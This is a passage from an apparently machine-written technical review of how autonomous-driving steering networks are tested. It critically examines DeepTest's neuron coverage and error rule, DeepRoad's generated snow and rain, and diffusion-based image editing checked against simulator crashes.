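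Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their rain and fog may not match real weather, whose appearance depends on many factors, including the position of the sun and the size of the drops. Later studies replaced the Photoshop filters with learned image models.

### The search for higher coverage

DeepTest counts a neuron as active if its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. A filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of values, so DeepTest averages the grid and treats the filter as one neuron. In a network with memory, it counts each neuron separately at every time step.

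The researchers first applied the seven simple transformations (all but fog and rain) to 1,000 images at ten settings each. They wanted to know whether different alterations activate different neurons. For two sets of active neurons A and B, they measured the Jaccard distance,

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Different alterations did activate different neurons, except in Chauffeur's memory part. There the median distance was 0.002, so almost the same neurons were active whatever the researchers did to the picture.

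Trying every combination of transformations would take far too long, so DeepTest uses a greedy search, which keeps whatever works and builds on it:

1. Take an image from the pile, which at the start holds the seed images.
2. Apply two transformations in a row, with random settings.
3. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, save it as a test image and put it on the pile for further alteration. Also queue the two transformations for another try.
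4. Otherwise, try again with another pair. After a fixed number of failures, move on to the next image.

The table compares the coverage from 100 seed images with that from 7,000 simple variants of them and from the search.

| Network | Seed images | Simple variants | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, image part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
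| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Tian and colleagues describe the coverage gain from seed images to search as around 100%. The plain average of the five relative gains is 75%, or 94% without Rambo's third part, which had almost no room to improve. The search raises coverage efficiently, using only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. But it can repeatedly alter an already altered image, so the distortions accumulate.

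Higher coverage is useful only if it is related to how the network steers. To show that it is, Tian and colleagues correlated each image's coverage with the steering angle. The rank correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three are statistically significant, but in a large set of images even a very weak correlation will be. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks, so coverage was almost unrelated to the angle for Chauffeur and Rambo. Epoch's correlation is strong, but it means that coverage rises as the steering moves from one side to the other. A search for images with many active neurons would therefore tend to select images on which Epoch steers one way. DeepTest's search partly avoids this because it looks for newly activated neurons rather than a high count in a single image.

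### DeepTest's rule for errors

The simplest metamorphic relation would require the same steering angle before and after the change. Tian and colleagues considered this too strict, because a car can safely take slightly different lines along the same road. They tied the tolerance to the network's ordinary error instead. With θᵢ for the driver's angle on the seed image, θ̂ᵢ′ for the network's angle on the altered image and MSE_orig for the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, the output passes if

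(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ′)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

The number λ sets how lenient the test is.

This is only loosely a metamorphic relation, because it compares the new output with the human driver's angle rather than the network's own earlier output. If the network was already badly wrong on the seed image and the fog made no difference, the software would still report an error under fog. This was probably uncommon, because the images that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, while the seed images they were made from had an MSE of only 0.035.

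A bigger weakness is that a less accurate network gets an easier test. DeepTest lists an MSE of 0.10 for Epoch, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.05 for Rambo, so the rule allows Epoch twice Rambo's squared error. Epoch also had by far the fewest reported errors. These counts are therefore not a valid way to rank the three networks.

Tian and colleagues knew that some alterations change the correct steering. Their remedy was a filter that keeps a transformation at a given setting only if it hardly affects the network's average error:

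|MSE_altered − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

If rotating the images by 30 degrees makes the average error jump, the filter drops that setting, on the assumption that the correct steering angle has changed. But the average error also jumps when the correct angle is the same and the network fails on the altered images. If adding 100 to the brightness made a network fail on every image, the filter would discard the setting and DeepTest would report no errors from it.

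The filter applies only to the simple transformations. Leaving the rain and fog images unfiltered is reasonable, since those effects don't move the road. But the images from the greedy search are also unfiltered, which is harder to defend because they combine the same rotations, shifts and enlargements that the filter is meant to catch. Tian and colleagues explain that they could not isolate the effect of one transformation in a combined image.

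### What the 6,339 errors consist of

With λ at 5 and ε at 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. The researchers checked them and judged 130 to be false alarms, where the steering was safe.

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
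| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

The paper's text gives totals of 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog, but its tables have them the other way around. The tables must be right, because the counts for the individual networks add up to the totals only that way.

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from one network, Rambo, which failed on 4,112 images with added fog. If the researchers added fog to all 5,614 images of the Udacity test set, Rambo failed on 73% of them. These failures probably reflect one weakness rather than thousands of separate ones. Rambo works on the differences between consecutive images, and fog may cause failures by reducing contrast, which makes those differences smaller. Pei and colleagues had already warned against judging a test method by the number of failures it produces, since slight changes to one failing image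 can yield any number of others with the same cause. Video makes this problem worse, because 100 consecutive failures at 20 frames per second cover only five seconds of driving.

The 130 false alarms are 2% of the total, but that average is low because fog cases make up so much of the total. The rate was under 1% in fog and 8% among the simple transformations. The researchers judged the cases themselves and call the check subjective and approximate. A person can tell from a single still image that a car is heading for the ditch, but would find it much harder to judge whether a steering angle four degrees off is safe.

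### A tolerance of 3.4 or 13.7 degrees

The rule counts only errors larger than √(λ × MSE_orig). For Chauffeur, with λ at 5 and an MSE of 0.06, that threshold is √0.3, or about 0.55 on Udacity's scale. If 1 on that scale means 25 degrees, the threshold is about 13.7 degrees.

The 0.06 that DeepTest gives as Chauffeur's reported MSE may be a root mean squared error (RMSE). Ul Haq and colleagues list the RMSE that Udacity reported for the same network as 0.058, which rounds to 0.06. If Tian and colleagues did put an RMSE in the MSE column, the true MSE would be 0.06², or 0.0036, and the tolerance would be √(5 × 0.0036) = 0.134, or 3.4 degrees. This is an inference from comparing the two papers, not a documented error.

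Other figures support the same conclusion. Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.092 for Chauffeur, which is an MSE of 0.0085, about a seventh of 0.06. The accuracies in DeepXplore imply MSEs of 0.0004 to 0.0009 for its three networks on Udacity data, although Pei and colleagues may have used a different unit. However, DeepTest also labels its own measurements as MSE, and those are just as large. Even if the label is wrong, the software may have put 0.06 into the formula unchanged, which would still make the tolerance 13.7 degrees.

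The next table shows how much depends on this and on the choice of λ. The tolerances are for Chauffeur. The counts cover all three networks and use ε = 0.03 for the simple transformations.

| λ | Tolerance if 0.06 is the MSE | Tolerance if 0.06 is the RMSE | Errors, simple | Errors, fog | Errors, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 1.5° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 3.4° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
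| 10 | 19.4° | 4.7° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

With a tolerance of 13.7 degrees, a network could drive straight on in a curve where the driver steered 10 degrees and still pass. Every reported error would then be large, and DeepTest would have missed many smaller but dangerous ones. With a tolerance of 3.4 degrees, many of the 6,339 reported errors could be modest, not far above the 2.5 degrees that Ul Haq and colleagues accept. If these angles are treated as errors in the direction the car points, an error of 13.7 degrees at 30 km/h moves the car a metre sideways in half a second, while an error of 3.4 degrees takes two seconds. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the car would crash, because that depends on the frames that follow.

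The filter is ambiguous in the same way. With an ε of 0.03, a transformation can raise the average squared error from 0.06 to 0.09, an increase of half, or from 0.0036 to 0.0336, roughly nine times the original error.

### When the change alters the right answer

Suppose the software shifts an image 100 pixels sideways. If the image is 640 pixels wide and the camera has a 60-degree field of view, the road now appears roughly 10 degrees from where it was. A single image doesn't show whether somebody knocked the camera, in which case the car should steer as before, or the car is pointing 10 degrees off the road, in which case it should steer back at once.

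DeepTest assumes the first explanation, at least for small shifts. NVIDIA's engineers assumed the second when they trained PilotNet to steer back from shifted and rotated views. A network that had learned this well would change its steering when DeepTest shifted the picture, and the software would report an error if the change was large enough. The rotations also differ, since DeepTest tilts the picture as if the camera had rolled to one side, while NVIDIA simulated a car pointing the wrong way. It is therefore hard to interpret the 56 errors reported for translation, 13 for rotation and 23 for shear.

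Changing the brightness, contrast or blur, or adding rain or fog, is safer because the road keeps its shape. But if brightening turns the whole image white, including the lane lines, the image no longer contains enough information to work out the steering angle, even though the original angle is still correct. Fog can also change the correct speed, though the networks in DeepTest control only the steering.

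Removing colour from an image plainly shouldn't change how a network steers. Ul Haq and colleagues tested three networks on single-colour versions of the Udacity test images and found that their steering changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. But one of those networks, Chauffeur, had hundreds of reported errors when rain was painted onto images.

*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes VR-Drive, a system that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and renders it from a randomly moved camera instead of shifting pixels in the image. Because the camera moved and the car did not, the correct path is unchanged. VR-Drive trains on these images and comes with a benchmark of moved cameras. The same paper cites experiments in the CARLA simulator in which driving got worse when the sensors were arranged differently in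 training and testing. Training on several arrangements helped.

### Retraining on altered images

A natural fix for a network that fails in fog is to train it on foggy images. Tian and colleagues added rain and fog to the images from one Udacity recording. They added a random 66% of the altered images to Epoch's training data, then tested the network on the remaining 34% and the unaltered versions of those images.

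| Test images | MSE before | MSE after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The paper highlights a 46% drop in the error in rain, but the random split makes this result much less impressive. At 20 frames per second and 50 km/h, neighbouring frames were taken only 70 centimetres apart. For any test image, the chance that at least one of the two neighbouring frames went into the training data is 1 − 0.34², or about 88%. The network had therefore been trained on near-copies of most of its test images, labelled with the correct steering.

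After retraining, the network did better on the rainy images than on the clear images they came from, which fits this explanation. Rain should not make steering easier, but having memorised near-copies of the rainy images would. Memorising can't account for everything, since the error on clear images of the same road barely fell, and some of the improvement may come from a real tolerance of the painted effects. Finding out would require testing the network on a different road, ideally in real rain.

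Pei and colleagues also retrained networks, but only ones that recognise handwritten digits. They reported that adding 100 generated images to the training data improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding random images or adversarial ones, which contain small changes calculated to fool a network. They labelled the generated images by majority vote among the networks, which works only if most of the networks are right.

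### The dispute over neuron coverage

Critics object that the coverage score depends heavily on the network and the threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports that wrong behaviour still appeared after that. In DeepXplore, ten random images covered less than 4% of the driving networks, but in DeepTest, 100 seed images covered 97% of Rambo's third part. Because the score can vary this much, it gives a tester little idea of when to stop.

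Coverage also counts each neuron separately, although a network's decisions depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of inadequate testing with a network that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Their own measure would not expose this error, because a red car activates one neuron and an ordinary face activates the other. A test set with both images gets full coverage without including a red nose.

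Even when a coverage-guided tool finds many errors, coverage may not be the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors more likely come from the part of the search that deliberately looks for failures. DeepTest does not settle the question. If the 820 errors from its greedy search come from the 1,339 images listed for that search, 61% of the images failed, a high rate. But the paper does not compare this with the rate for random pairs of transformations, and such heavily altered images might fail just as often without guidance.

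Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest experiment on the question in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for producing adversarial images and added a term that rewards more even activity across each layer, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in all, and compared coverage with three qualities of a test set.

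| Quality of the test set | Strongly positive results, out of 64 | Negative results, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds failures | 2 | 33 |
| Images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| Outputs are varied | 3 | 21 |

Higher coverage thus tended to go with fewer failures and stranger images. The last row resembles the pattern in Epoch because some answers activate more neurons than others, and raising coverage pushed the images towards those that activate more.

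This is strong evidence against maximising coverage for its own sake, but it has limits as evidence about driving. Only two of the eight networks steer a car, while the others recognise digits and small photographs. A "failure" here is a successful adversarial attack, which is not much like a natural change to the image such as fog. The design also makes a trade-off likely, because a search that has to raise coverage as well as cause errors will usually cause errors less often. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and are not claiming that coverage is useless.

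The same trade-off had appeared in DeepXplore. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding coverage to the search reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues did not see this as a loss, since they wanted different kinds of failure rather than many copies of one. They measured variety by how much the pixels differed from the seed image, and it increased in every run. But an image that differs more from its seed may just be more distorted, which is what Harel-Canada and colleagues found when they checked whether the images looked natural. To find out whether higher coverage reveals more causes of failure, someone would have to sort the failures by cause.

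Defenders of coverage have mostly responded with better versions of it. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, concentrate on the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions, and report that their measure helps to judge how varied a test set is in meaning. A 2023 proposal by Yuan and colleagues, called NLC, drops the threshold altogether, because a threshold treats outputs of 0.21 and 0.9 as the same. For a layer with m neurons, it adds up how strongly every pair of neurons varies together, ignoring the sign:

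NLC of a layer = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of neurons i and j|

The total for the network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments it did better than the older measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC is not a measure of coverage, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two images. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any image that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the smaller outputs come first, all four images are kept and the score is 62.5. If the larger ones come first, the score is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order could lower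 the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers have no target score at which to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues reply that developers should push it as high as they can, and Kim and colleagues agree that it could still be useful for guiding a search.

The original neuron coverage has neither of these defects, because it never falls and ends at 100%. Its weakness is the link between the score and dangerous steering. DeepTest's three correlations are the most direct evidence on that link for driving networks, and two are close to zero.

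### Metamorphic testing since DeepTest

Metamorphic relations have held up better than neuron coverage, and researchers have extended them from single images to whole driving systems. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) combines them with DeepXplore's idea of comparing systems. It also reviews earlier work, including the tool Decictor, which makes small changes to the surroundings without altering the best route, then looks for cases where the car leaves that route. Another approach in the review uses metamorphic relations to filter out false alarms from automatically generated scenarios, whereas DeepTest's researchers had to filter out false alarms by eye.

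A relation can require the output to change in a particular direction instead of staying the same. For example, putting a school zone in front of the car should make it slow down, and a tester can check for that without knowing the exact speed. Until recently, experts had to write these relations by hand. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract relations from traffic rules and then to find recordings that suit them, since a highway drive is no use for testing a school-zone rule. It can then generate the altered version of a real recording. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) combines metamorphic testing with a generative model and a digital twin, a simulated counterpart of the real system. An automatically extracted relation can be wrong, which produces false alarms or hides real failures.

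Current end-to-end networks, which plan a path instead of a single steering angle, still have trouble with altered images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests them on noisy, foggy, snowy and brightened versions of nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. It has the network adjust itself while running, without labelled answers, whereas DeepTest retrained the network beforehand. Averaged over six designs, the adjustment recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy in fog, 26.0% in snow and 24.7% under changed brightness. The recovery in the rate of predicted collisions was 23.3% in fog, 19.9% in snow and 32.2% with changed brightness. Fog had the largest recovery in path accuracy but not in collisions, so a large gain in path accuracy need not bring an equal gain in safety, even on the same altered recordings.

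## Generating bad weather and new scenes with learned image models

DeepTest made its fog and rain with Photoshop filters, and the results don't look much like weather. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the fog as a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke and the rain as lines drawn over a dry scene. Real rain wets the windscreen and blurs the view. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a network fails on one of these pictures, it is hard to tell whether the network or the picture is at fault.

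The filter's fog is also physically inaccurate, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the usual physical model, the fraction of contrast left at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. If 5% is left at 100 metres, a lane marking 10 metres ahead keeps 74% of its contrast and one 50 metres ahead keeps 22%. A filter that halves the contrast everywhere makes the near marking too faint and the far one too clear. A network that steers by the nearest stretch of lane line could therefore fail in the filter's fog but work in real fog, while one that needs to see far ahead could do the opposite.

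Standard robustness benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that their fog uses fixed settings and covers every image uniformly, whereas driving research often simulates the physics of fog. But a 2018 presentation at ASP-DAC, an electronic-design conference, warned that physical models of raindrops and fog may not be very accurate in practice, and proposed learning to generate difficult images instead. Snow is even harder to describe with a rule because it changes the road surface and roadside trees in different ways.

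### How DeepRoad learns snow and rain

The ideal training data would be pairs of photographs taken from the same spot, one in sunshine and one in snow. Such pairs are rare, so DeepRoad uses UNIT, an image-translation network that needs only a set of sunny pictures and a separate set of snowy ones. UNIT has three parts for each kind of weather:

- An encoder, E, compresses a picture into a list of numbers. The same scene should produce the same list whatever the weather.
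- A generator, G, turns such a list back into a picture.
- A discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to fool it.

To add snow to a sunny picture x, the software encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snowy generator, which gives G_snow(E_sun(x)). Training also requires that a picture survive the trip into snow and back:

x ≈ G_sun(E_snow(G_snow(E_sun(x))))

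This discourages UNIT from losing the road, since it would then have nothing to rebuild the road from. But UNIT could still move the road, because a network that shifted every road slightly to the left when translating an image, and shifted it back when translating the image back, would meet the requirement perfectly.

The sunny pictures came from the Udacity data. For each kind of bad weather, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a single YouTube video. The snow video shows a drive in North Carolina, and the rain video is an hour-long recording of rain on a car roof, made for relaxation. The researchers manually removed frames with moving wipers because the wipers could have spoiled the generated images. Because each condition came from one video, UNIT may have learned the look of a particular camera and place along with the weather.

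### DeepRoad's error counts

DeepRoad counts an error when the network's steering on the generated image differs from its steering on the original by more than a chosen limit. Unlike DeepTest's rule, this compares the network with itself, so it measures consistency and ignores accuracy. A network that always steered straight ahead would have no errors under this rule.

The researchers tested three networks from the Udacity challenge: Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, whose design is not public.

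| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The two test recordings contain 20,826 images. If the counts cover both recordings, Autumn's steering changed by more than 10 degrees on 56% of the snowy images, compared with 1.6% for Rwightman. Even 10 degrees is a lenient limit, four times the error that Ul Haq and colleagues accepted.

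Autumn's results in rain are very odd. The count is 5,279 images at every limit, so the steering changed by more than 40 degrees on each of them. If 1 on Udacity's scale means 25 degrees, that is a change of more than 1.6 on a scale that runs only from −1 to +1. Autumn's average error on unaltered images was below 1 degree.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is that Autumn steers by the motion between frames, while DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If the generated texture flickers from one frame to the next, the flicker will register as violent motion in Autumn's input. Rambo, the network that failed so often in DeepTest's fog, also works on differences between frames. Nobody has shown that flicker caused Autumn's errors, but a fair test of such a network needs video whose frames are consistent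 with each other.

Rwightman had the fewest inconsistencies, although it ranked below the other two networks in the Udacity challenge. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but Rwightman may instead respond less to the image in general. A count of inconsistencies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

They acknowledge that they had no good standard for realism, so they printed examples for readers to judge. They also warn that UNIT may leave out trees or cars. A missing tree hardly matters for a network that only steers, but removing a car directly ahead changes the correct output for a network that also brakes.

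### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The published version of DeepRoad added an image check that could run while the car is driving. If the camera image differs too much from the training data, the system does not steer and alerts the driver to take over.

The check uses VGGNet, a widely used image-recognition network, to describe an image's content and texture. It reduces this description to three coordinates and averages the image's distances to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. With a limit of 2.5 on this average, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

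Rejecting a fifth of ordinary sunny images would make the system nearly unusable, because the driver would constantly have to take over. The results may also overstate how well the check distinguishes rain from sunshine. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube and the sunny ones from the Udacity recordings, so the check could partly be detecting a difference between cameras.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on real images. Running it on their generated snow would have shown how close that snow comes to real snow, with almost no extra work. The two halves of DeepRoad also conflict. One half tests how a network steers in generated bad weather, but if the other half's input check works, a network trained only in sunshine won't have to steer in a blizzard, which it can hardly be expected to do anyway.

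Later systems use other warning signs. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026), a summer school lecture, describes SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SelfOracle treats a large reconstruction error as a warning. Stocco reports that it correctly predicted 76% of misbehaviours six to nine seconds ahead. Another approach runs several versions of the driving network and treats disagreement among them as the warning.

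### Diffusion models inside a driving simulator

Image generation has since moved from networks like UNIT to diffusion models, as *AtteConDA* (2026) describes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts with a noisy image and removes the noise step by step until the result fits a text description. Testers can use a pretrained model to generate a desert or a dust storm without collecting footage of one.

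Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, placed such models between the Udacity driving simulator and the network under test. The network receives an edited version of each camera image, while the simulator still moves the car and detects crashes. Failures in this study are therefore cars leaving the lane or hitting something, which are much easier to interpret than a change in steering angle. The researchers compared three ways of editing:

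- Instruction editing gives the model the whole image and a command such as "change season to autumn". If the command has too much weight, the road changes as well.
- Inpainting copies the road from the original and repaints everything else. The simulator knows exactly which pixels are road.
- Inpainting with refinement then partly blurs the result with noise and cleans it again, so that the old road and the new surroundings fit together. A map of the edges in the original image guides this step, but it can still alter the road.

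They left out rain and snow because a slippery road might require different steering, and the simulator's physics would not change with the picture. This makes the expected answer more reliable but excludes the weather DeepRoad set out to test. They kept winter as a season, however, and an image model prompted for winter may well add snow.

Diffusion models are slow and can produce drastically different consecutive frames. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained CycleGAN, a faster image-translation network, on the diffusion images to imitate each editing method under each condition. The table shows the overhead for the PilotNet design.

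| Editing method | Time per image | Length of a test run | Images the filter rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15.7 min | none |
| Instruction editing | 0.9 s | 76.9 min | about 48% |
| Inpainting | 1.2 s | 53.2 min | under 1% |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2.2 s | 74.1 min | 12% |
| CycleGAN imitation | 0.012 s | 16.0 min | none given |

Instruction editing is the fastest diffusion method per image, but its test run takes the longest because the software has to replace nearly half of the images. The imitation adds only 2% to the length of a run, although preparing it took a lot of computing. The whole study used more than 1,000 hours on graphics processors.

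### How well the filter detects a changed road

The filter in the last column compares the road before and after editing. A separate network marks the road pixels in both images, and the software scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and discards any image below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose that limit by comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns.

To check the filter, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. Half of the pairs had passed the filter. A verdict counted if at least two-thirds of the participants agreed.

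| Filter's decision | People: same road | People: different road | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejected | 16 | 20 | 18 |

The paper reports that the filter wrongly accepted 3% of the images, or 3 of the 87 pairs with a verdict. But a tester uses only the 51 accepted images, and 3 of those (6%) had a changed road. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%.

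The filter makes many more mistakes in the other direction, rejecting pairs that show the same road. Of the 36 rejected pairs with a verdict, people thought 16 showed the same road. The 48% rejection rate for instruction editing therefore probably overstates how often it changes the road. If people disagreed with the same proportion of that method's rejections, about 27% of its images would have a changed road.

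Those wrongly rejected images may also be some of the most useful, because the filter's network has to find the road in the edited picture and will probably fail most often where the road is hard to see. DeepTest's filter had a similar flaw.

### The 600 failures

Baresi and colleagues tested four networks: the PilotNet design, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer type called a vision transformer. Each network drove under nine conditions with each editing method, for a total of 108 drives. The researchers used an autoencoder to group the conditions by how much they differed from the training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were familiar; autumn, desert and winter scenes were in between; and dust storms, forests and night were unfamiliar. The table shows the total collisions and lane departures for all four networks.

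| Editing method | Familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's built-in conditions produced 31 failures, and the paper highlights that generated conditions revealed 20 times as many. Much of this difference may come from extra driving under the generated conditions, because the simulator offers few built-in ones (times of day, rain, snow and fog). For instance, if covering those took four drives per network, generated conditions would have revealed about three times as many failures per drive.

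More than two-thirds of the failures come from instruction editing. The filter rejected far more of the instruction-edited images than of the others, and people in a second survey rated the accepted ones as the least realistic. The filter checks only the road, so an image can pass with unrealistic surroundings. Baresi and colleagues concede that such images may have misled the networks. They also point out that the instruction-edited images were much further from the training data than the others. Either explanation would produce the same counts, so the 189 failures from the two inpainting methods are better evidence of real weaknesses.

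Some of the cars failed while steering very smoothly. With instruction editing and unfamiliar conditions, Epoch failed in 87.5% of the track's sectors, yet its steering changed less than half as abruptly as usual, possibly because it had stopped responding to the bends.

The researchers also trained the networks further on a mix of original and generated images, then tested them in the simulator's own conditions. Failures fell by 35.2% on average and by up to 81.7% in fog. This is a better test than DeepTest's retraining experiment because the test images did not come from the image generator. Some of the gain could still come from the additional training rather than the generated images.

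A final experiment used CARLA, a more detailed simulator, and InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and a lidar. InterFuser had no collisions or traffic violations with the original images. With edited ones, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. For this test, the filter also checked that the same pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights were detected before and after editing. But a filter of this kind compares the position and apparent size of traffic lights, not their colour. The experiment used the CycleGAN imitation, which redraws the whole picture, and Stocco lists colour bleeding as a known fault of image translation. If the editing made a red light dull or greenish, it caused the violation. Someone would have to inspect the 25 lights in the edited images to check whether this happened.

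### Why a few invalid images matter

Even a small share of invalid images can account for most of the reported failures. Write v for the share of test images with a changed road, g for the network's failure rate on those and f for its failure rate on valid images. The share of failures that come from invalid images is

vg / (vg + (1 − v)f)

Suppose that v is 6%, as in the survey, and that the network fails on half of the invalid images. If it also fails on 20% of the valid images, invalid images cause 14% of the failures. If it fails on only 1% of the valid images, invalid images cause 76% of the failures. So as the driving network improves, testers can rely less on a reported failure unless they check the image.

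A single distorted frame hardly changes a car's path. But an image translation network such as CycleGAN alters similar images in similar ways, so if it distorts a bend in one frame, it will probably distort the bend in the next few too.

Tools that search for failures add to the problem. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for industry, describes CADiffusion, which edits road images so that lane detection fails. A mask limits where it can edit, and an edge map preserves the shape of the road. Without these limits, the easiest way to make lane detection fail would be to erase the lines. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) similarly tests an object detector, using a diffusion model adapted to real road scenes. The labels stay correct only if the model neither adds nor removes an object.

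### Generated images compared with real ones

A generated image that looks realistic to people can still affect a network differently from a photograph. Lambertenghi and Stocco examined this in a 2024 study, which Stocco summarises in his lecture. They took matching simulated and real images, used two translation networks to make the simulated ones look real, and compared how driving and vehicle-detection networks behaved on the generated and real versions. The usual quality scores for single images correlated only weakly with the networks' prediction errors, and several correlated in the wrong direction. A score based on road overlap correlated moderately with the errors, and Baresi and colleagues adopted it for their filter.

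Recent generators do very well when judged only on appearance. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a panel of AI models to judge photographs and generated images of bad weather. The panel accepted 93.3% of both the real rain images and those made by the image editor Qwen. For snow, it accepted 91.7% of the real images and 92.5% of the generated ones. The panel probably rejected some real images because light snow can look like clear weather. A generator can therefore match or exceed the acceptance rate of photographs by making the weather more obvious.

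The same study measured the distance between the generated images and real bad-weather photographs in a network's internal representation, and the two sets remained clearly different. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the generated images began as pictures of clear days and show different scenes from the real photographs.

*RealWeather*, published in August 2026, works on driving video and aims for consistency over time, which DeepRoad lacked. It generates drops on the windscreen, splashes, reflections on wet roads and the effects of the wipers, which Zhang and colleagues had to cut from their training data. It also warns that measures of how well an edit preserves the scene can mislead, since some competing methods distort the scene less only because they add less weather. A filter like the one Baresi and colleagues used has the same problem, because it would give a perfect score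 to an image that the editor left unchanged.

Training networks on generated weather offers some indirect evidence that it resembles real weather. Few photographs show the same scene in both clear and bad weather, so *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trains an image network mostly on scenes from the CARLA simulator, which can show both. This network then adds bad weather to real photographs, and those images train a second network to label every pixel of a street scene. The second network scored 78.57% on real bad-weather photographs from the ACDC dataset without having trained on any real bad weather, compared with 78.8% for an earlier method, SoMA. The score measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the types of object.

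The generated weather must therefore resemble real weather considerably, at least for recognising roads and cars. But some faulty images can do little harm in training, because thousands of good ones outweigh them, whereas in a test each faulty image can produce a false failure. A more direct comparison would be to film a road when it is dry and again in the rain, add generated rain to the dry recording, and check whether the same network makes errors in the same places in both rainy versions.

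## Steering error compared with driving in a simulator

Most tests on altered or generated images count steering errors rather than crashes, so their value depends on how closely the two are related. A few research groups have measured this by scoring networks on recordings and then having the same networks drive. Nearly all of this driving took place in simulators or on model cars, where a crash does little harm.

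### Forty-five networks in CARLA

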